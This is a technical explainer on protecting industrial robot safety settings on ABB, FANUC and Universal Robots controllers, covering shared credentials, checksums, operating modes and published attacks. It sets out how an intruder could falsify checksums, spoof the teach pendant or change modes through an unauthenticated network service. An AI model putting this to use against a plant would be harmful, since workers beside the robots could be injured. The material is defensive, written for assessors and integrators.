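Shared codes cause a different problem. If a plant gives six technicians one master code for 40 FANUC robots and one of them leaves, it has to change the code on all 40. Until it does, the former employee still has a code that works on every robot. If a limit changes, the code does not show which of the six changed it. Schneider Electric's *Account Management Guidelines*, written for its MGFlex product and not for robots, advise against shared accounts and recommend giving each user only the permissions they need. ABB's system supports this, but only if the plant creates personal accounts. If the whole maintenance team logs in as "service",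 the plant still cannot tell which member made a change.

Engineering PCs and backups can hold copies of credentials. A technician may save a password in a file or leave RobotStudio logged in. On FANUC controllers, the code numbers are part of the robot's backup, so a plant should store backups as carefully as the codes. If someone loads a backup that contains different codes, the controller raises an alarm, and someone has to enter the previous master code and then the newly loaded one. This protection is weaker after an image restore in which someone initialises the DCS parameters, because the factory default then replaces the previous code. The plant should restrict who may restore images and check the codes afterwards.

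A *service account* is a login for software, such as a program that collects production figures overnight. ABB's *Security guidelines* for developers require a PC program to log on to the robot controller with a user name and password. They recommend checking the controller's digital certificate, because an attacker who intercepts the connection could otherwise obtain those credentials. This check does not protect against the misuse of an account with too many rights. If an integrator saves time by giving the reporting program an engineer's rights, anyone who takes over the PC it runs on can load a safety configuration. A program that only collects figures should not have the right to write to the controller, and the same caution applies to an account that an owner gives to an AI agent.

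### Which controller checks the password

A password protects the robot's speed limit only if an intruder cannot bypass the component that checks the password. That component could be the engineering software, the main controller or the safety controller.

The engineering software is the weakest place to enforce user rights. ABB's *AC500-S safety user manual*, which covers a safety PLC, tells engineers to set up user management in the programming project so that only safety personnel can access the safety modules. This helps against a colleague who opens the project by mistake. But if nothing else checked the user's rights, someone could bypass the restriction by using other software to communicate with the controller directly.

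If the main controller checks the password, direct communication no longer bypasses the check. But if the safety controller accepts any correctly formatted configuration from the main controller, malware that has taken over the main controller could skip the check and pass on the 1,500 mm/s limit. Even a long random password would not help, because the malware would not need to enter it.

If the safety controller makes the check itself, the malware has to supply valid credentials. This is much stronger, but still imperfect when the technician types the password into a screen that the main controller runs. The malware could record the password, or show 250 on the screen while it sends 1,500. Full protection would require the technician to confirm the value through a separate channel that the main controller cannot alter.

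It is unclear from the makers' documents which design each robot uses. ABB manages the Safety Services right alongside ordinary rights such as access to the controller's disks, which suggests that the robot's general software handles the login. ABB does not state in its instructions whether the safety controller verifies the right again. FANUC keeps the DCS parameters in a separate area of memory but does not specify which processor compares the code. Universal Robots calls its three passwords independent, but this describes what they unlock, not where the robot checks them.

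An assessor should therefore ask the maker in writing whether the safety controller itself checks a user's authority before accepting a new configuration. Without a clear answer, it is safer to assume that someone who controls the main controller may also be able to change the limit.

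## Checksums and signature numbers

If a password fails to stop someone from raising the 250 mm/s limit, the plant may still be able to detect the change. ABB, FANUC and Universal Robots controllers all provide a *checksum* of the safety configuration, a short number that software calculates from the settings. FANUC calls its checksums *signature numbers*. If a technician records the number after validation and finds a different one a month later, somebody has probably changed the configuration. An unchanged number is harder to interpret, because checksums are much less reliable at detecting deliberate changes than accidental ones.

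### How a checksum catches accidents

Suppose a safety configuration has only two entries, with a limit of 250 for the worker's zone and 1,500 for the rest of the cell. A simple checksum adds the entries and keeps the last two digits of the total. The total is 1,750, so the controller stores 50 alongside the entries. If a memory fault later changes 250 to 258, the total becomes 1,758 and the checksum becomes 58. This doesn't match the stored 50, so the controller can raise an alarm instead of enforcing the corrupted limit.

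A sum misses some errors. If the two entries were swapped, the worker's zone would have a limit of 1,500 mm/s, but the total would still be 1,750. A *cyclic redundancy check* (CRC) catches such errors because its result also depends on each digit's position. In outline, it treats the data as one long number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. Real CRCs use binary numbers and a form of division without carrying, but ordinary division illustrates the method. Writing 250 and 1,500 side by side gives 2,501,500, and dividing by 97 leaves a remainder of 64. With the entries swapped, the number is 1,500,250 and the remainder is 48.

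Engineers choose the divisor to suit the faults they expect in memory chips and cables. With a suitable divisor, a CRC of *n* bits catches every single-bit error and every burst of errors up to *n* bits long. Larger random errors can go undetected. If such an error is equally likely to produce any of the 2ⁿ possible checksum values, the check misses it about once in 2ⁿ times, which is 1 in 65,536 for 16 bits and about 1 in 4.3 billion for 32 bits. If a fault scrambled the configuration once a day, a 16-bit check would miss one roughly every 179 years, and a 32-bit check would miss one roughly every 12 million years.

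### Why the odds do not cover deliberate changes

These odds apply only if the change is random. Someone who replaces 250 with 1,500 can also replace the checksum, because calculating it requires no secret. In the simple example, the two entries now add up to 3,000, so the person stores 00 beside them and the controller's check passes. A longer checksum doesn't prevent this, because a computer recalculates 32 bits as easily as 16. On an ABB robot, RobotStudio calculates the checksums automatically when it saves a configuration.

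Comparing the controller's checksum with a copy of the old one kept elsewhere normally reveals deliberate changes as well as accidental ones. Someone tampering with the settings can store 00 in the controller, but the signed report in the office still shows 50.

CRCs were designed to detect faults, not to stop a skilled person from finding different data with the same checksum. A matching CRC is therefore weaker evidence against skilled tampering than "1 in 4.3 billion" suggests. A *cryptographic hash* is a checksum designed to make finding such data infeasible in practice. But anyone can calculate a hash, so an intruder who can replace both the data and the stored hash still goes undetected unless the plant has its own copy of the original hash.

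A *keyed code* removes that possibility by including a secret key in the calculation. An intruder who writes 1,500 cannot produce the matching code without the key. The robot's safety controller would need a copy of the key, stored where the main controller could not read it. The software that prepares configurations would also need the key, or access to a separate device that holds it. If the key were in a file on the engineering PC, an intruder on that PC could use it as easily as the technician. If the maker put the same key in every robot, someone who extracted it from one cabinet could use it against all the others.

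A *digital signature* uses two keys. The private key creates signatures, and the public key can only check them. The safety controller would hold only the public key, which need not be secret but must be protected against replacement. A safety engineer could keep the private key on a smart card and sign the configuration after checking the 250 mm/s limit. The safety controller would then refuse an unsigned configuration with a limit of 1,500 mm/s, even if the intruder had full control of the main controller.

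A signature shows who approved a configuration, but the approved limit may be wrong or out of date. If the engineer had signed last year's configuration, before the plant created the worker's zone, that signature would still be valid. The safety controller would therefore also need a version counter to reject old configurations. The plant would need someone available to sign when a technician replaces a broken tool at night, and a procedure for a lost smart card.

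FANUC defines its signature numbers as CRCs of the DCS parameter values, so they are not digital signatures, despite the name. Each is 32 bits long. ABB gives neither a length nor an algorithm in its instructions for verifying the checksum, so an assessor has to ask whether it is a CRC, a hash or a keyed code.

### What each maker's number covers

An ABB configuration has an overall checksum for the whole installation and, if the integrator uses protected groups, one for each group. ABB suggests grouping related settings, such as all the zones in one group and all the checks in another. In a cell grouped this way, raising the limit to 1,500 mm/s would change the checksum for the checks but not the one for the zones. It would also change the overall checksum, which covers the part of the file where RobotStudio stores the group checksums.

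A group of settings that is identical on every robot should have the same checksum on each, so one expected value can serve 40 cells. But the corners of a worker's zone and the zone's speed limit often differ between cells. If the integrator leaves them out of the groups, changing them affects only the overall checksum. A plant that compared only the group checksums would then miss the change in the speed limit from 250 to 1,500, so it should also record each robot's overall checksum.

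An ABB checksum can change for harmless reasons. According to ABB, upgrading a configuration to a newer version may change the overall checksum and possibly the group checksums. In the ABB user forum thread *Does rewriting the Safety of Safemove without applying any changes alter the checksum?*, a user had heard from an ABB representative that the checksum includes the time of saving. Saving an unaltered configuration again would then produce a new checksum, although the user believed that loading the same file again would not. The claim is second-hand, but an integrator can test it by saving the same configuration twice. If it is true, technicians may get used to harmless changes and stop investigating new checksums.

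FANUC provides four signature numbers. One covers all DCS parameters, and the other three cover the same areas as the three local codes. An edit in any of those areas could endanger the worker, so a plant that monitors only one number should choose the one that covers all parameters.

FANUC's signature numbers do not cover the code numbers, so all four stay the same if someone replaces the master code with their own. A match therefore does not show that the plant still controls who can apply changes.

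The signature number depends on the current values, so a technician who raises a limit on Friday and restores it on Sunday also restores the old number. Anyone who checks only the number on Monday will find nothing wrong. But the controller also displays when each number last changed. The plant should record this time along with the number, because in this example it would reveal the change on Sunday.

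Universal Robots' PolyScope software displays a checksum of the safety settings, which a technician can compare with the one recorded at validation. According to *Safety Checksum*, a post on the company's forum, the robot also sends the checksum to other computers over one of its network interfaces, in a data package that was undocumented at the time. The robot sends this package only if the safety settings have been applied to its internal controller, so a program that reads the checksum should treat a missing value as a reason to investigate.

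### Who compares the numbers

A checksum reveals a change only if someone has kept the old value, compares it with the new one and can trust the part of the system that reports the new one.

The old checksum is easy to keep because ABB's safety report includes it. A signed paper copy of the report in a locked cabinet is enough, and nobody can alter it over a network. A copy on the engineering PC is less secure because an intruder who prepares the new configuration there could also edit the old report.

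The simplest way to compare checksums is by eye. During validation, ABB has the tester compare the checksum in the report with the one on the teach pendant to confirm that the report describes the loaded configuration. The tester can tap the checksum to see the full string in a larger window, which matters because two long strings may differ only in the part that a small display leaves out. ABB's controller also logs a changed group checksum, but that helps only if someone reads the log.

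People forget such checks, so ABB also describes an automatic comparison by a safety PLC. The integrator enters the expected group checksums in the PLC, which reads the current ones through a program in RAPID, ABB's robot programming language, and compares them. The PLC can get the overall checksum in the same way. ABB's example doesn't cover what happens if the values differ, so the integrator has to decide. The PLC could, for example, keep the robot from starting in automatic mode.

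This arrangement works well against mistakes. Suppose a technician restores a backup from before the plant created the worker's zone. The pendant may still show the configuration as Locked, but the restored configuration has the old overall checksum. A PLC that checks for the newer one can stop the robot before anybody enters the zone.

### Who reports the new number

The RAPID program runs on the main controller, which is not safety-rated. Someone who controls the main controller could alter the program so that it keeps sending the old checksum. The safety controller would then enforce a limit of 1,500 mm/s, while the PLC would receive the checksum for 250 mm/s and find a match. A PLC with a higher performance level would not help, because its comparison, though correct, would still use the false checksum.

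The table shows how the comparison would fare against different people, assuming that the PLC checks the overall checksum.

| Who raises the limit to 1,500 mm/s | Would the PLC's comparison reveal it? |
|---|---|
| A technician who forgets to report the edit | Yes |
| Someone with a stolen login that can load configurations | Yes, unless the login also lets them edit the RAPID program |
| Someone who controls the main controller and has found a way to load a configuration | Perhaps not, because they could alter the number that the PLC receives |
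| Someone who can also edit the safety PLC's program | No, because they could replace the expected number |

An engineer who loads safety configurations often also writes robot programs, and a plant may give both permissions to one account. An attacker who steals that login gets both. Splitting the permissions between two accounts would take little effort and would make the PLC's comparison much more useful.

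Integrators have built less formal versions of the same connection. In another thread on ABB's user forum, *Safety Checksum To PLC*, one user suggests a background program that regularly makes a local backup, reads the checksum from a file in that backup and sends all or part of the number to the PLC. Another user points to ABB's functions for reading the checksums directly and sending them over a network connection. Both methods depend on a program in the main controller. Sending only part of the number also makes an accidental match more likely.

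The thread began with a user asking whether the checksum could reach the PLC over PROFINET, a common industrial network, or over its safety-rated extension. The first reply allowed that a direct way might exist by now. The answer matters a great deal, because a number that came straight from the safety controller over a safety-rated connection would not depend on the RAPID program. An assessor should put the question to ABB, along with two others:

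- Could hostile software on the main controller change the checksum before the RAPID program receives it?
- Does the safety controller recalculate the group checksums? ABB describes it as extracting them from the loaded configuration, which leaves open whether it also checks them against the settings.

Checking the pendant as well as the PLC gives a second reading, but the two may not be independent. If the main controller supplies the number shown on the pendant, the same intruder could falsify both. Researchers have made industrial robots display false information in experiments.

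A keyed code could solve the problem. The PLC would send the safety controller a new random number, and the safety controller would reply with a code calculated from that number, its current checksum and a secret key. The main controller could pass the messages along, but it could not produce the reply without the key. It also could not reuse an earlier reply, because the random number would be different. The checksum functions that ABB lists for RAPID only read values and do not include such an exchange.

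### FANUC's change announcement and latch

A FANUC controller can compare signature numbers itself. Its annunciation menu shows the current total and a previous one that someone has confirmed, each with a date. The controller recalculates the current number at every power-up, so the two differ after the restart that brings the 1,500 mm/s limit into use. An output signal, which the integrator can connect to a lamp or a PLC, stays on only while the numbers match. A broken wire would also turn the lamp off and prompt someone to investigate.

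Confirming the new number turns the signal back on and requires the master code, which lets plants separate duties in a way the apply operation does not. Technicians who know only the Position/Speed code can apply a new speed limit but cannot confirm the new signature number. The lamp stays off until the safety engineer confirms it with the master code, but the robot can still run in the meantime unless the integrator has programmed the PLC to prevent that. Someone who knows the master code can make and confirm the change alone.

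FANUC warns plants not to use this output for safety, because it may fail under some fault conditions. For example, if the output stuck on, the lamp would still indicate a match after a real change.

The controller also has a *latch*, which stores a copy of the signature numbers when an input signal turns on. Four other signals show whether each current number still matches its stored copy. These signals belong to the function that links the robot's safety signals, so an integrator could presumably use them to stop the robot. It is unclear from FANUC's description whether the comparison is safety-rated. The input also needs protection, because anyone who can turn it on after raising the limit can replace the stored copy with the new number. A key switch would be a better way to control the input than an ordinary robot program.

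An external PLC can also read the numbers and compare them with its own copy. FANUC sends all eight numbers, four current and four latched, through normal outputs that are not safety-rated. Each 32-bit number occupies two groups of 16 bits. If an integrator connects only one group to save wiring or programming, a random change has a 1 in 65,536 chance of going undetected instead of 1 in 4.3 billion. Keeping the reference outside the robot is an advantage over the latch, but someone who controls the main controller might still be able to falsify the new number before it reaches the PLC.

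### Rockwell's safety signature

The safety PLC that holds the expected checksum also needs protection. Rockwell Automation, an American maker of industrial controllers, gives its safety PLCs a signature that both reveals and restricts changes. According to the company's *Safety view parameters*, the controller calculates an ID from its memory contents and stores it with the date and time. While this *safety signature* exists, it restricts editing in much the same way as locking the safety program does. Engineers have to delete the signature before they can edit freely, and they can delete it only while the program is unlocked.

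Rockwell Automation's *Safety Lock/Unlock dialog box* allows separate passwords for locking and unlocking, though a plant may have set neither. *Run-mode protection* also prevents anyone from deleting the signature while the controller is in Run mode, even if the safety program is unlocked. According to Rockwell's older *GuardLogix Controllers User Manual* (2012), nobody can delete the signature while the controller is in Run mode with its key switch set to RUN.

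In the example cell, an intruder who wanted to replace the expected checksum in such a PLC would first have to take the PLC out of Run mode if run-mode protection were on. That would normally interrupt production and attract attention. If the key were set to RUN, somebody would have to turn it by hand. On the ABB robot, by contrast, a changed checksum produces a log entry but does not itself prevent the new configuration from running.

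These barriers protect the expected checksum only if the integrator has stored it in the safety part of the PLC's program, because the signature does not cover the ordinary part. Rockwell Automation's *GuardLogix 5580 and Compact GuardLogix 5580 Controllers* (2025) also has a section on settings that do not affect the signature, so an assessor should find out which of them the cell uses.

A Rockwell signature can also help locate a change. Rockwell Automation's *Safety Signature Hierarchy* describes a separate ID and time stamp for each element of the safety program. ABB's protected groups serve a similar purpose, but the integrator has to create them. An engineer can use Rockwell's *Generate Signature Report command* to list when each element last changed, with the latest changes highlighted. The software saves the list on the engineering PC, so the plant should keep another copy elsewhere.

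A Rockwell safety PLC also compares configuration signatures with the modules that read its gate switches and scanners. According to Rockwell Automation's *Safety I/O Configuration Signature*, the PLC connects to a module only if both hold the same signature. Nobody has to remember to compare the numbers, and a mismatch prevents the connection instead of just turning off a lamp. If a similar rule applied between a safety PLC and a robot's safety controller, the comparison would no longer need the RAPID program.

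Automatic comparisons can fail too. Rockwell Automation reported a fault that affected safety devices set up with a particular generic profile. If an engineer changed such a device's signature through an online update, the connection stayed open, leaving the PLC and the device with different configurations. Integrators should therefore test the comparison. With nobody in the cell, they can load a harmless but different configuration and check that the robot does not start.

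### External monitors for Universal Robots

Universal Robots' *BEHCO Checksum Utility* describes a product from another company, BEHCO, that lets external hardware monitor and report the checksum of e-Series arms, which include the UR5e. According to the page, manufacturers that use safety PLCs usually monitor their checksums, and changed safety settings could cause a cell to fail a compliance audit.

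Such a monitor could store the old checksum outside the robot and compare it with the current one far more often than a technician would. It should catch an authorised technician who raises the Reduced-mode limit to 1,500 mm/s and forgets to report it. How well it would work against an intruder depends on where it gets the checksum, which the product page does not explain. If the robot's ordinary software sends the checksum, someone who controls that software might be able to keep sending the old one. A buyer should ask the supplier which part of the robot provides the checksum and what the monitor does if it stops arriving.

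## Operating modes and mode selectors

A checksum covers only stored settings, but the protection around a robot also depends on its *operating mode*. Suppose the example cell still has its validated 250 mm/s limit, and the checksum on the teach pendant matches the signed report. If a technician switches the robot from automatic to manual, the safety controller turns some checks off and others on. Switching modes doesn't edit the configuration, so the checksum may stay the same, and an assessor who compares only checksums would miss the change in active checks.

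Robots commonly have three modes:

- In *automatic* mode, the robot runs a finished program by itself, at any speed the safety configuration allows.
- In *manual reduced speed*, a person moves the arm with the pendant or tries out a program, and the tool moves at 250 mm/s at most.
- In *manual high speed*, a person tests a program at speeds up to those of production.

FANUC calls these modes AUTO, T1 and T2. The 250 mm/s limit for manual mode applies everywhere in the cell and is separate from the limit in the worker's zone, which has the same value.

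### Which safeguards apply in each mode

In automatic mode nobody is steering the arm, so people rely on fences, sensors and configured limits for protection. According to Universal Robots' *Operational Mode*, people may be in the safeguarded space in this mode only if safeguards protect them or the integrator has validated the application for limited power and force. The worker who collects parts in the example cell is allowed there only because the zone's speed limit protects them.

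Universal Robots advises keeping everyone outside the safeguarded space wherever possible, even in manual mode. This is often impractical, because a technician teaching the arm to grip a part may have to stand next to the gripper. FANUC permits trained programmers and maintenance technicians to work inside the safeguarded space.

The effect of opening the gate also has to depend on the operating mode, because a technician could not teach the robot with the gate open if opening it always stopped the arm. Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Remote Control Interface e-Series* distinguishes safeguards that always apply from those that apply only in automatic mode. If the integrator connects the gate as an automatic-mode safeguard, opening it stops production, but a technician can still move the arm in manual mode.

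ABB lists which SafeMove checks run in each mode.

| ABB check | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Tool speed, including a zone's own limit | Active | Not active |
| Speed of each axis | Active | Not active |
| Tool force | Active | Not active |
| Position of tool and axes, tool orientation | Active | Active, but a person can recover from a violation with the enabling device |
| Standing still | Active | Depends on the configuration |
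| General manual-mode limit of 250 mm/s | Not active | Active |

The limit in the worker's zone is therefore off in manual mode. This matters little at reduced speed, because the general limit holds the tool, wrist and elbow to 250 mm/s throughout the cell. The integrator can set that limit lower but not higher.

ABB's list has a single entry for manual mode, covering both reduced speed and high speed. If "not active" applies to both, SafeMove would not limit the tool to 250 mm/s in the worker's zone while a technician tests a program at 1,500 mm/s. No one should collect parts during a high-speed test until a test in an empty cell has shown whether the limit applies.

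The position checks are also weaker in manual mode. When the arm violates one, the technician can acknowledge the violation by releasing the enabling device and then continue moving the arm. This is necessary because an arm that has entered a forbidden zone could otherwise never leave it, but it means that a zone border stops the arm and alerts the technician without reliably keeping the arm out.

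Two stored settings can weaken the reduced-speed limit. For some arms on gantries and similar mounts, ABB's safety controller cannot check the speed of the tool. It instead limits the speed of each axis to values that only approximate the configured speed, and ABB makes the user responsible for confirming that the resulting speed is low enough. An integrator can also exclude a robot from the safety configuration, and the safety controller then does not check its manual reduced speed. Both settings are part of the configuration, so changing either should change the checksum, unlike changing the mode.

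### What the enabling device does

The *enabling device* is a three-position switch on the teach pendant. In manual mode, the arm can move only while somebody holds the switch in its middle position. Releasing the switch or squeezing it hard stops the arm, because a frightened person may do either. FANUC calls it the deadman switch and rates both it and the emergency stop at PL e.

The device works best when the arm is slow. If a technician needs half a second to react, a tool at 250 mm/s travels 125 mm before they let go. At 1,500 mm/s it travels 750 mm, about the length of a person's arm. Braking adds to both distances.

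Universal Robots requires extra steps to enable manual high speed. According to its *PolyScope X Software Handbook* (2026), someone must first allow it in the password-protected safety settings. The technician then raises the speed with a slider and confirms the change. If nobody presses the enabling device for five minutes, the limit returns to 250 mm/s. A colleague who picks up the pendant before then could still get the higher speed without expecting it. Universal Robots also tells users to restrict the arm's space with joint limits or safety planes when using manual high speed.

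An enabling device detects that a hand is holding the switch, but not whose hand it is or whether that person is watching the arm. It also protects its holder better than it protects anyone else in the cell, so Universal Robots allows for an additional device for a second person. FANUC sells a function that lets one pendant operate several robots in turn, and a technician using it must also be sure which robot they have selected.

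The enabling device has no effect in automatic mode. After a switch between automatic and manual, Universal Robots requires the technician to release the device fully and press it again before the arm can move, so someone who happens to be gripping the pendant during the switch does not set the arm in motion.

Some Universal Robots arms come without an enabling device. The company links the 250 mm/s limit of manual reduced speed to having one configured, so an assessor should not assume that the limit applies to an arm without one.

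### Who or what chooses the mode

The traditional *mode selector* is a key switch on the controller cabinet. A technician turns the key to manual, pulls it out and takes it into the cell, so nobody can switch the robot back to automatic while the technician is inside. All three makers now offer ways to choose the mode without a key on the cabinet.

ABB's keyless selector replaces the key with a choice on a screen. ABB advises plants to withhold certain rights from regular users, including one that concerns the mode selector, so the user account controls access to the selector, as the key did. The safety controller reports the mode through signals that a RAPID program can read but not set, so editing an ordinary robot program is not enough to make the controller report a false mode.

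Each of these signals turns on when somebody requests the mode, so it does not prove that the change is complete. ABB's description of the signals does not make clear which component accepts the request or whether a PC could send one over the network. Unless ABB clarifies this, it is safest to treat the keyless selector as no more secure than the accounts that can use it.

On FANUC controllers with external mode selection, two safety signals set the mode to AUTO, T1 or T2, replacing the mode switch on the operator panel. FANUC rates the function at PL e. FANUC America's *External Mode Select* advertises the option as a way to set the mode from a safety PLC or the cell's own controls.

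The external system then sets the mode, and whether a remote command can change it depends on what the integrator connects to that system. If the safety PLC passes on the position of a key switch beside the gate, a remote command cannot change the mode. If the PLC takes the mode from a button on a touch screen, anyone who controls that screen's computer can change it. Someone who can rewrite the PLC's program can choose the mode in either case.

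FANUC also offers a mode select menu for robots without a mode switch. An assessor would ask which credentials the menu requires and whether anything other than the pendant can access it.

Universal Robots defines two *operational modes* for its robots, manual and automatic, and treats high speed as an option within manual. A reply in *Getting into manual mode*, a thread on the company's forum, lists three ways to switch between them: a safety input, a password on the pendant, or a network interface called the Dashboard Server. Only one of these methods can control the mode at a time.

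The safety input is the closest to a traditional key. According to Universal Robots' *PolyScope 5*, the selector can be a key switch with redundant wiring or a pair of signals from a safety PLC, and the pendant then cannot change the mode. The Dashboard Server cannot change it either. Universal Robots explains in its wiring instructions that the integrator assigns the input in the safety settings. Removing that assignment therefore requires the safety password, and it should change the checksum because it alters a stored setting.

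With the password method, a person sets the operating mode in PolyScope. On PolyScope X, they choose automatic mode on the screen and enter the Operational Mode password. On PolyScope 5, a robot whose owner never set that password reports its mode as "NONE" and presumably makes no distinction between people who may edit programs and people who may only run them.

The Dashboard Server lets another computer set the mode on PolyScope 5. After that command, nobody can change the mode on the pendant, and the mode password does not work, until another command returns control. Universal Robots intends the function for card readers connected by network cable and warns that the device should be near the robot. The *PolyScope X Software Handbook* also lists the Dashboard Server as a way to change modes, but a plant should check whether its version supports the command.

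*CVE-2020-10265*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, describes the Dashboard Server as lacking any authentication or authorisation on e-Series software from version 5.0. Since PolyScope 5.10, owners have been able to turn off unused services and restrict which computers may connect. Universal Robots recommends sending Dashboard Server traffic through an encrypted connection that requires a login.

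| Selector | What decides the mode | Can a remote command change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Key switch on the cabinet | The position of the key | No, if the controller takes the mode only from the switch |
| ABB keyless selector | A request from a user with the right to make it; the accepting component is unclear | Unclear |
| FANUC external selection | Two safety signals, usually from a safety PLC | Only if the PLC's program acts on remote commands, or an intruder rewrites it |
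| FANUC mode select menu | A choice in the menu | Unclear |
| Universal Robots safety input | A key switch or a safety PLC | No, if a key switch is wired directly to the input |
| Universal Robots password | PolyScope | The Dashboard Server may be able to take over |
| Universal Robots Dashboard Server | The latest network command | Yes |

### What a remote mode change could do

If a technician is teaching a Universal Robots arm with the gate open and software elsewhere on the plant's network switches the arm to automatic mode, the technician's enabling device no longer works. However, the open gate now keeps the arm still if the gate is an automatic-mode safeguard, and the mode change does not start a robot program.

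The robot must be in *remote control*, a setting separate from the operating mode, before a program can be started over the network. According to Universal Robots' *Dashboard Server Commands*, the robot returns an error message when it is not in remote control and receives a command that requires it. The commands for releasing the brakes and starting a program require remote control, but the command for setting the mode does not appear to. On PolyScope X, a person selects remote control on the pendant's screen, and can do so only after the robot is in automatic mode.

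PolyScope 5 also will not load an installation file over the Dashboard Server if the file changes the safety settings and a person must confirm the change.

The danger is greater if a colleague outside sees the automatic screen, assumes that the cell is empty, closes the gate and presses Play. A remote command could also switch a running robot from automatic to manual. If an enabling device is configured, the arm could not then move unless someone held the switch, so the likely result is lost production. But manual mode allows people to edit programs, which automatic mode prevents.

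A robot powered off in remote control restarts in remote control. A technician who restarts it should therefore check the remote control setting as well as the operating mode before entering the cell.

### ABB's service and commissioning modes

ABB's safety controller has its own mode, in addition to the robot's operating mode. A tab on the teach pendant offers the normal *safety supervision mode* and two others for maintenance. Neither maintenance mode requires a new safety configuration.

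In *service mode*, all safety supervision is off. A technician might need this if a wrongly drawn zone kept stopping the arm during repairs. The outputs that normally report violations stay at "no violation", so a safety PLC that monitors only those outputs would not detect that supervision is off. The two Premium versions of ABB's SafeMove have a separate signal that shows when service mode is active, and it is worth connecting to the PLC.

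ABB allows service mode only in manual mode, so no one can use it to remove the 250 mm/s limit from the worker's zone during production. As soon as someone selects automatic or manual high speed, the safety controller ends service mode and turns supervision back on, even if a technician forgot to leave service mode. The safety PLC's configured stops remain active during service mode, so a stop button that the integrator has connected through the PLC still stops the arm.

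The weak point is the arm's speed during the service work. ABB describes service mode as allowing movement without limitations and does not say that the manual limit of 250 mm/s still applies. If the check on that limit is also off, only the main controller, which is not safety-rated, keeps the arm slow. A faulty or malicious program could then move the arm much faster than the technician expects. The technician would depend on the PLC's stops and on releasing the enabling device in time.

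Integrators use *commissioning mode*, which removes a different layer of protection, before the safety PLC is working. A signal of zero activates ABB's stops and signal-controlled checks, so the robot could not move if the PLC were not yet connected. In commissioning mode, the safety controller holds selected signals high so that they trigger neither stops nor checks.

If someone used commissioning mode in the finished example cell, the gate signal might no longer stop the arm, and a speed limit triggered by a scanner's signal might never switch on. The motors have no power in automatic mode while commissioning mode is active, so nobody can run production this way. In manual mode the arm can presumably move, and a person beside it may be relying on a stop that the override has disabled. The configuration determines which signals the override affects, so a reviewer should check whether they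 include emergency stops.

The two modes therefore leave different things for the technician to rely on:

| | Service mode | Commissioning mode |
|---|---|---|
| SafeMove checks | Off | Checks that depend on selected signals do not activate |
| Stops from the safety PLC | Active | Selected ones overridden |
| In automatic mode | Ends, and supervision returns | Allowed, but the motors have no power |
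| User right required | Safety Services | Commissioning mode |
| Sign on the pendant | Status bar | Status bar |

The status bar helps the person holding the pendant, but a second person in the cell may not see it and has no enabling device unless the integrator has provided one. The technician should therefore send everyone else out of the cell before using either mode.

ABB applies a similar restriction when the safety controller no longer has the arm's correct position, which can happen if an axis was moving during a power cut. The supervision functions cannot run then, and the robot moves only in manual mode at reduced speed until someone synchronises the two controllers.

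Universal Robots handles one of the same problems with a narrower mode. If the arm is already outside a limit when someone powers it on, the robot starts in *recovery mode*, which lets a person move the arm back. A fixed limit that users cannot change restricts this movement. FANUC's manual describes a *bypass mode* for working without a safety PLC on some networks, so a FANUC cell needs the same check as an ABB one to find out which stops are missing while someone is using that mode.

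### Is a software selector weaker than a key?

Nobody can turn a mode selector's key over a network, so an intruder who controls every computer in the plant still needs someone at the cabinet to turn it. A technician who carries the key also knows that no colleague can switch the robot to automatic.

The advantages of a key-operated mode selector depend on somebody removing the key. A technician who changes modes ten times a shift has good reason to leave it in the switch, where any passer-by can turn it. A key left in the wrong position can also help a remote intruder, as in the Triton attack on a petrochemical plant's safety controllers. After an accident, nobody can tell from the switch who turned the key or when.

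Removing the key protects the mode setting only if the component that reads the switch is trustworthy. If the main controller read the switch and reported its position to the safety controller, malware on the main controller could report a false position. Redundant wiring from the switch to safety inputs avoids this, and FANUC's external selection and Universal Robots' safety input both allow it. A selector wired this way can be as hard to change remotely as a key switch on the cabinet, and the integrator can put it where its user can clearly see the cell. Universal Robots requires an external selector to be outside the safeguarded space.

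FANUC's PL e rating for these inputs covers broken wires and failed contacts, but if an intruder changed the safety PLC's program, the PLC would send a valid signal for AUTO.

Software selectors have the advantage that they can record who changed the mode. A personal ABB account could identify the technician if the controller logs the change and the plant does not share accounts. The Operational Mode password on a Universal Robots arm is shared, so it could not identify which technician used it.

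PolyScope X keeps an audit log of security-relevant configuration changes for 90 days. A plant that investigates an incident after four months would not find entries from the time of the incident unless it had exported the log earlier. To read the log, an administrator must also enable SSH, a remote login service that Universal Robots advises owners to disable when they do not need it. A change of mode may not count as a configuration change, so a plant that relies on the log can test this by switching modes once and checking whether an entry appears.

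Universal Robots envisions a card reader that sets the operating mode through the Dashboard Server. Cards identify people better than a shared key does, and a plant can cancel one card without replacing the others. But the robot acts on the network command whether or not anyone has used a card. Another computer that can reach the Dashboard Server could send the same command from outside the building, and the reader would have no record of it.

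A software selector is weaker than a key if a network message alone can change the mode, but it can be stronger if a person still has to act at the cell. For example, if a card reader releases a switch that the integrator has wired to the safety inputs, the plant gets a record of who changed the mode, and someone must still be at the robot to change it.

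## Published security tests and real attacks

Security researchers have broken into industrial robots several times, and intruders have reached the safety controllers of at least one real plant. The danger to the worker in the example cell depends on which controller the intruder changes. If they take over only the main controller, the safety controller still stops the arm when it exceeds the 250 mm/s limit in the worker's zone. Headlines use "hacking a robot" for attacks on either controller, so readers can seldom tell from them whether anyone got past the safety controller.

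### An ABB controller in 2017

*An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) describes tests on an ABB IRB140 arm with an IRC5, an older ABB controller. The researchers assumed an attacker who could reach the controller over a network but had no valid login. They found several common kinds of flaw, including built-in passwords, memory errors and a login system that software could switch off. Together, these flaws gave them full control of the main controller. They could also alter the teach pendant, because it loaded its software from the main controller without checking who had produced it.

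The researchers sorted the possible attacks into five classes:

- changing the settings that keep each motor on its planned path
- showing the operator a false state of the robot
- changing the robot's real state without the operator noticing
- altering the robot's program
- falsifying the calibration data that relate sensor readings to the real angles of the joints

The researchers tried only some of these attacks on the real arm. In one test, they halved a control setting for a single joint and moved the arm in a straight line. The tool strayed by less than 2 mm, which can ruin a machined part but poses little danger to a bystander. In another, they changed the pendant's display to show manual mode with the motors off while the robot was in automatic mode with the motors on. A technician who believed the display might walk up to an arm that an intruder could start at any moment. In the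 example cell, opening the gate should still stop the arm, because the gate signal goes to the safety controller and does not depend on the pendant's display.

The researchers also prepared false calibration data but never started the robot with them, because they expected the arm to damage itself. A technician who normally operated the robot looked at the values and agreed. The claim that an intruder could wreck the arm this way is therefore based on expert opinion and the researchers' reading of the software.

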